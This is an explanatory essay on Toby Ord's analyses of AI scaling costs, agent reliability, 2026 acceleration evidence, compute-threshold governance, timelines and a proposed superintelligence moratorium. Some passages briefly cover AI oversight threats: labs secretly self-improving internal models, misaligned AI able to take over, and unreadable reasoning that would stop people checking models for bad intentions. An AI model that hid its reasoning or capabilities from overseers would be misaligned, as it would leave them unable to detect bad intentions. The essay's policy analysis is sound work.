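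Scaling up RL had still been cheap, because companies started with so little of it. If RL adds 1 per cent to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL. He suspected that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and could now only give models more time to think.

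The evidence for this is thin. It comes mostly from charts by one company, OpenAI, of one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart. The million-fold figure also depends on two outside estimates of how inference compares with training. The calculation assumes that RL methods stay about as efficient as they were. If researchers find better practice problems or waste fewer attempts, the same compute will produce larger gains.

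### The half-life of an AI agent

Short test questions are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job that takes hours. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore estimates each agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every seven months, based on 170 tasks mainly in software and machine learning. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks behind its running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

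In May 2025 Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, however far it has got. If its 50 per cent horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks are sequences of smaller ones, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. The model fitted fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15 minutes.

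Humans did not fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord mistakenly wrote that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25 per cent at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be about 0.4 per cent, and the human advantage was larger than he thought.

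In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate for AI as well. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k to be about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and it was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

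The correction raises agents' predicted success rates on long tasks and lowers them on short ones. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the predicted chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 25 per cent under the old model to about 35 per cent. But the longest task it is predicted to complete 99 per cent of the time shrinks from about 3.5 minutes to about 12 seconds.

The second figure is much less certain. With the human k of 0.37, the same formula would give a person with a four-hour horizon an absurd 99 per cent horizon of about 0.15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, and Ord notes that METR's gives 99 per cent horizons about twenty times longer, or roughly four minutes here. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but concludes that nobody knows how long a task today's agents can do with 99 per cent reliability. This matters for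 any job where one failure in a hundred is too many.

Hamilton's result also doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that when some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them together makes the failure rate appear to fall, even if the rate is constant within each task.

### What an hour of AI work costs

A longer time horizon is less useful if it is very expensive to reach. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, Ord divided the cost of a task at an agent's time horizon by the task's length in human hours to get an hourly rate that can be compared with a person's wages. He read the figures off a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grew as its budget increased.

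For each agent he found a "sweet spot", the task length at which it cost least per hour of human work. The cost at that point ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs climbed quickly on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord suspected that the rising trend was partly due to companies spending more on compute. He compared the newest agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than practical.

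He called this moderate evidence. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates based on o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. That would bring o3's hourly cost below human wages. He also had data on only a few models and did not plot their costs against release dates, so he had not directly measured how the hourly cost changes over time.

Ord's essay on agents is about the cost of reaching the highest level of ability available at the time, so it is consistent with any fixed level getting cheaper. In February 2025 he estimated that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper chips. Suppose an agent costs ten times a human's wages when it first manages a certain task. If the price of that task also fell fourfold a year, an agent would match the human's wages in about 20 months.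 By then, newer agents may be doing longer tasks at high prices.

The cost of the newest agents can therefore rise while the cost of any given task falls, and the falling cost makes Ord's finding less worrying for companies that want to use agents. He predicted that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. If prices fell fourfold a year, an agent that cost ten times too much would become affordable in less than two years, and that wait would get longer only if the hourly cost of the newest agents kept rising. The main doubt is whether running agents on long tasks gets cheaper as fast as training a model of fixed ability did.

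### Progress did not slow in 2026

Ord never put a date or a number on the slowdown he suspected, but if labs had nearly run out of cheap ways to scale RL and pre-training had stalled, progress should have become harder to sustain after 2025. Instead, progress seems to have sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In a late 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's models began to improve on this index about twice as fast in late 2025, which let the company catch up with OpenAI and take the lead.

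METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

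The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise the old pace. But METR's separate tests of public models also point to fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. That is a reason to distrust any exact figure for the pace, but even METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic does not show a slowdown.

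None of this shows that progress has become cheap, because a capability index records the score a model reached but not what it cost to get there. Some of the speed could come from companies using more inference, as Ord suspected. To measure that share, outsiders would need to know how much compute each result took.

### What drove the acceleration

Pre-training, which Ord had described as stalled, has continued to improve models. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Using these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, then published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities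 for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also shows loss falling over time.

Ord may have been right about 2024 and 2025 but wrong about what came next. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If this is correct, the stall was real but temporary, and the new rate of improvement may not last because part of the sudden gain is catching up.

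A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that Ord's steep cost curve was wrong, because companies can lower loss with better methods as well as with more compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. That points to better methods. By Ord's January 2025 figures, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold to double the pace. If training compute still grew only fourfold, better methods would have to supply a factor of 36 each year instead of three, which means improving more than three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar answer of about two and a half to three times.

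So each gain may still require far more compute than the last, as Ord says, while researchers reduce the compute needed for all of them much faster than they used to. He had mentioned this possibility in *The Scaling Paradox*, but his October 2025 essays concentrated on compute and left it out, which was their main weakness as a guide to 2026.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI itself, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, companies have begun to use AI to find better methods before scaling became unaffordable, an outcome Ord had said might justify the expense.

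Others dispute how much AI contributed to the speed-up. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's pace on the Epoch index also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic may have got the same boost from RL a year later. If so, Ord's judgement that the cheap gains from RL were nearly exhausted would look premature, at least for Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a view closer to Ord's. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more of it. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour alone would speed up progress about three and a half times, but ten times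 of both would speed it up tenfold. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in experimental compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops below half. Compute would still be one of the main limits on progress, but much of it would go into experiments, whereas Ord's essays mostly count what companies spend on training and running their models.

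## What does he think should be done about AI?

Ord's first detailed advice to a government came before language models were a political issue, and most of it was about who is responsible for preparing for rare disasters. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) set out how Britain could use the shock of Covid-19 to prepare for worse disasters. Angus Mercer ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the organisation behind the report, and most of the eleven authors worked there or at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk. They warned that "we are currently living with an unsustainably high level of extreme risk", which Axios quoted in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021).

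The main remedy Ord and his co-authors proposed was to change how government manages risk. In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, Ord asked the government to copy a structure that large companies already use. The people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate risk office checks their work, and independent auditors check both. To extend the idea abroad, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, proposed annual meetings of national chief risk officers. It also proposed a light framework with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand that might grow into a formal treaty.

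On AI, *Future Proof* recommended more technical expertise in government, better tracking of AI progress, free computing power for safety research, and a commitment to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Britain has since created an AI Safety Institute and a public computing resource for AI researchers. These resemble the report's proposals, but many other people were asking for similar things, so the report may not have caused them.

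Ord's 2022 report *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* examines an earlier race to build a transformative technology. The United States began its bomb project because it feared Germany would build one first. By 1942, Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and the Americans carried on even after Germany surrendered. Companies and countries that justify speed by pointing to a rival could also be overestimating how close that rival is.

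### If the extra compute goes into using models

Ord's more recent advice follows from the shift he described in his scaling essays, from spending compute on pre-training to spending it on inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), he argues that the consequences depend on whether companies do the extra inference when customers use the model or inside the laboratory while training the next one.

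When a company finishes training a model, it can normally use the same chips to run perhaps millions of copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference when deployed, the chips can run only a hundredth as many. The first human-level systems would also be expensive. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a system that might have cost a dollar an hour could cost $10,000 an hour if its last two big jumps in ability came from inference instead of pre-training. Safety researchers could then study such systems, and politicians could see them demonstrated, before they were cheap enough to change the economy.

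Stealing a model would also be less worthwhile, because a thief who copies the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. The same goes for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The most important consequence for existing law concerns training compute, which regulators have used to identify dangerous models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Joe Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶, as does California's SB 53.

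Inference lets a smaller model perform like one above the line. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four tenfold increases:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

The model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The exchange rate ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the studies behind the rule, so the equivalent training compute could be as low as 10²⁶ or as high as 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the low figure is ten times the European threshold. The assumption that a model can make good use of so much inference is weaker, because many methods stop helping after a few tenfold increases.

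Cost also limits this, but mainly for widespread use. By Ord's round numbers for a GPT-4-level model, training takes about 10 trillion tokens of text and an ordinary answer takes about 1,000. With 10,000 times the inference, an answer takes 10 million tokens, so a million answers would use roughly as much compute as the training run. A company couldn't offer that to every customer, but someone with a hundred important questions could easily afford it, at about a ten-thousandth of the cost of training.

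In February Ord thought inference scaling might break the strategy of compute thresholds. By October, in a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that it complicates thresholds but does not mean governments should abandon them. The most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute, and they can also use extra inference.

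He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make heavy use of inference, though this rule would be harder to apply. They could also test what a model can do when given plenty of inference compute. European law, unlike SB 53, already allows for this. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and under the code of practice for advanced models, developers are supposed to take inference into account.

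Ord changed his mind about open models too. In October he wrote that inference scaling would make them only "somewhat" less important and might increase some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs good answers to a few questions and can pay for a lot of inference on each, so more models become dangerous in their hands.

Events in 2026 give further reason for doubt. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models. Ord's argument applies to open models that are expensive to run, and that expense doesn't hinder criminals who can use a cheap one. His February scenario also assumed that pre-training was stuck at around GPT-4's level, but it has continued to improve models, which helps anyone who can download them.

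### If it goes into training the next model

The second possibility worries Ord more. A laboratory could use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give those better answers without the extra inference, and then repeat the process with the new model. He calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and his example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go.

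AlphaGo Zero started with a network that estimated the best move and the likely winner from a position. On its own, the network played by something like intuition. DeepMind amplified it with a look-ahead search that ran the network thousands of times, and had two amplified copies play 25,000 games against each other. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the final results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

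After 36 hours the system was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Most of the system's strength still depended on search, but the network had learned a good deal of what search had found and could use it without extra computation.

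Nobody knows how much this would improve language models. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the system always learns from a correct result. Mathematics and programming come close to that, but most work doesn't. Ord added in October that the lack of any known success with language models "should give pause". If it did work, a company could quickly make its internal models much more intelligent without the public or regulators finding out. The EU's threshold would cover these models, but the duties apply only when a company puts them on the European market.

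For this reason Ord wants governments to require companies to disclose what their best internal systems can do and what improvements they plan in the near term. This recommendation has held up better than his forecast about pre-training. Even METR needed Anthropic's permission to see internal evidence for its assessment of the company and to publish it. The American government has asked companies for voluntary access to leading models before release, which gives officials some warning about a product. But Ord is concerned about the months before a company has any plan to release a model, when it can already use that model to build the next one.

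### Planning without a date

How urgent all this is depends on when very capable AI arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that people should stop picking a side between short and long forecasts. His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years after the essay's publication. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years.

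His main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong. The forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything. But he gave only a 27 per cent chance of this happening by then, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

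Ord warns ministers not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them. If some volcanologists expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years, a town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. He thinks governments do far too little to hedge against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared.

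Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI safety, that they may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. A one in five chance that AI arrives first would reduce its expected value by 20 per cent, a small loss if the book could do several times as much good as the alternatives. But early work has another advantage, because fewer people are doing it now than will be later. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments.

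If advanced AI arrived later, the world would also be different. By 2035 China might have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, a crash might have removed today's leading companies, and unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people not to compromise their principles to please whoever runs today's companies or governments.

He still gave 2038 in July 2026, in an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. By then, companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Ord thought it was credible but unlikely that this would cause an intelligence explosion. Programming is only part of AI research, he said, and he had seen little evidence that AI could find the new ideas that might still be needed. Even an extraordinarily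 intelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require.

Four months later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved sharply the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's findings. They calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Under even their most aggressive model, made less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been below 4 per cent.

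The economics-minded forecasts Ord relies on have also changed. In July he cited his colleague Tom Davidson's estimate that self-improvement might squeeze about five years of progress into one before levelling off. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) has since updated strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

On the other side, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found at an 80 per cent success rate, and 41 times as long as Google found. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but a weaker objection to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short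 tasks.

Ord recommends giving weight to the whole range of informed opinion, and part of that opinion has shifted, so by his own method he should probably change his forecast. If he gave the AI Futures Project a quarter of the weight, took the middle of its range, and assumed that everyone else saw no chance before 2028, he would get 12.5 per cent. That is already more than the 10 per cent he allowed for the three years to March 2029. The two forecasts describe different events, and he could reasonably expect a delay between automating office work and doubling the pace of science, but the delay would have to be long for his early numbers to stay the same.

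### Should the world slow down?

People who want to build advanced AI quickly often point to how much better it could make life. Ord takes up that kind of gamble in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024). Suppose a technology would multiply the value of life at every future time by k if humanity survives its arrival, and that the chance of survival is p. Going ahead is worth pk times the future without it, so the gamble breaks even when

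p = 1/k.

If life would become ten times better, the gamble is worth taking on expected value whenever the chance of survival is above 10 per cent. The discount rate does not affect this, because the benefit and the risk apply equally to every future year.

This apparent case for racing ahead compares the gamble only with never building the technology. A third choice is to build it later and more safely. Suppose the technology would make life ten times better, and that rushing gives a 50 per cent chance of survival while waiting fifty years gives 90 per cent. Rushing is then worth 5 times as much as the unimproved future, and waiting is worth almost 9 times as much if the future is long and nobody discounts it. The discount rate does matter in this comparison. At 1 per cent a year, waiting is worth about 5.8 times as much and is still better than rushing, but at 2 per cent it is worth only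 about 3.9 times as much. Ord rejects pure time preference, so he has a strong reason to wait. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a weaker reason, since many of them would die before the benefits arrived.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord questions whether speeding up progress in general is good. The value of making everything humanity will ever achieve happen a year sooner depends on what causes humanity's end. If an outside event fixes the date, people skip a year at today's level of progress and gain one at the much higher final level. If the final year is worth 100 times the present one, the net gain is 99 times the value of this year. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the end may also come a year sooner, in which case humanity loses a year and gains nothing in return.

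Ord estimates that nearly all existential risk comes from human activity, so the second case is a serious possibility. Still, faster progress could sometimes be better, because it could shorten a dangerous period or bring protective technology sooner. Ord concludes that it is safer to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which for AI means getting safety research and governance ahead of capabilities.

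By 2026 Ord was calling for a much stronger measure, a moratorium on superintelligence (systems that far exceed human intellectual powers), according to Wiblin's summary of the July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He prefers this to a pause because development resumes after a pause unless somebody objects, while a moratorium stays until somebody makes a convincing case for lifting it. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. He thinks a few companies have no right to impose that risk on everyone else, and that building superintelligence would be very hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it.

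He hasn't decided where to draw the line. It might be a ceiling on capability, a limit on how much capability can rise each year, or a cap on the compute that AI may use for AI research. His scaling essays imply that regulators would have to keep lowering a compute cap. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective research compute after two years. Ord acknowledges that developers might wait just below any line with large stocks of chips, ready to race when the ban ends. He suggests that governments could limit those stocks through the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

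Any moratorium would need the United States and China. Ord thinks they could agree once leaders see the threat to their own families and countries. He also thinks that trying to win the race is a poor strategy, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI would have a strong reason to attack first. For verification, he points to the Cold War, when the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Each side might similarly destroy the same number of AI chips in view of the other, but this would not show how many chips remained, and a hidden chip is much harder to spot than a bomber. Verification would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and on chips that report their location.

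He also puts unusual faith in moral norms. Intellectuals around 1900 widely expected people to use eugenics once science allowed it, yet researchers who could now attempt it mostly don't want to. He would like AI researchers to feel the same about training models to reason in ways people can't read. Today's reasoning models think largely in human language, which lets researchers check them for bad intentions, and Ord would ban work that takes away this ability. The norm might hold for a while, since laboratories already seem reluctant to train such models, but a company will be tempted to break it as soon as unreadable reasoning offers a large advantage.

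Ord's optimism about a treaty depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. He expects visible dangers to persuade leaders who now find the threat abstract. Yet he lists the loss of such warnings among the main risks of self-improving AI, because if AI improved suddenly, the world could miss the smaller disasters it would have learned from. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments would have to agree on a moratorium before seeing most of the evidence that Ord expects to persuade them.
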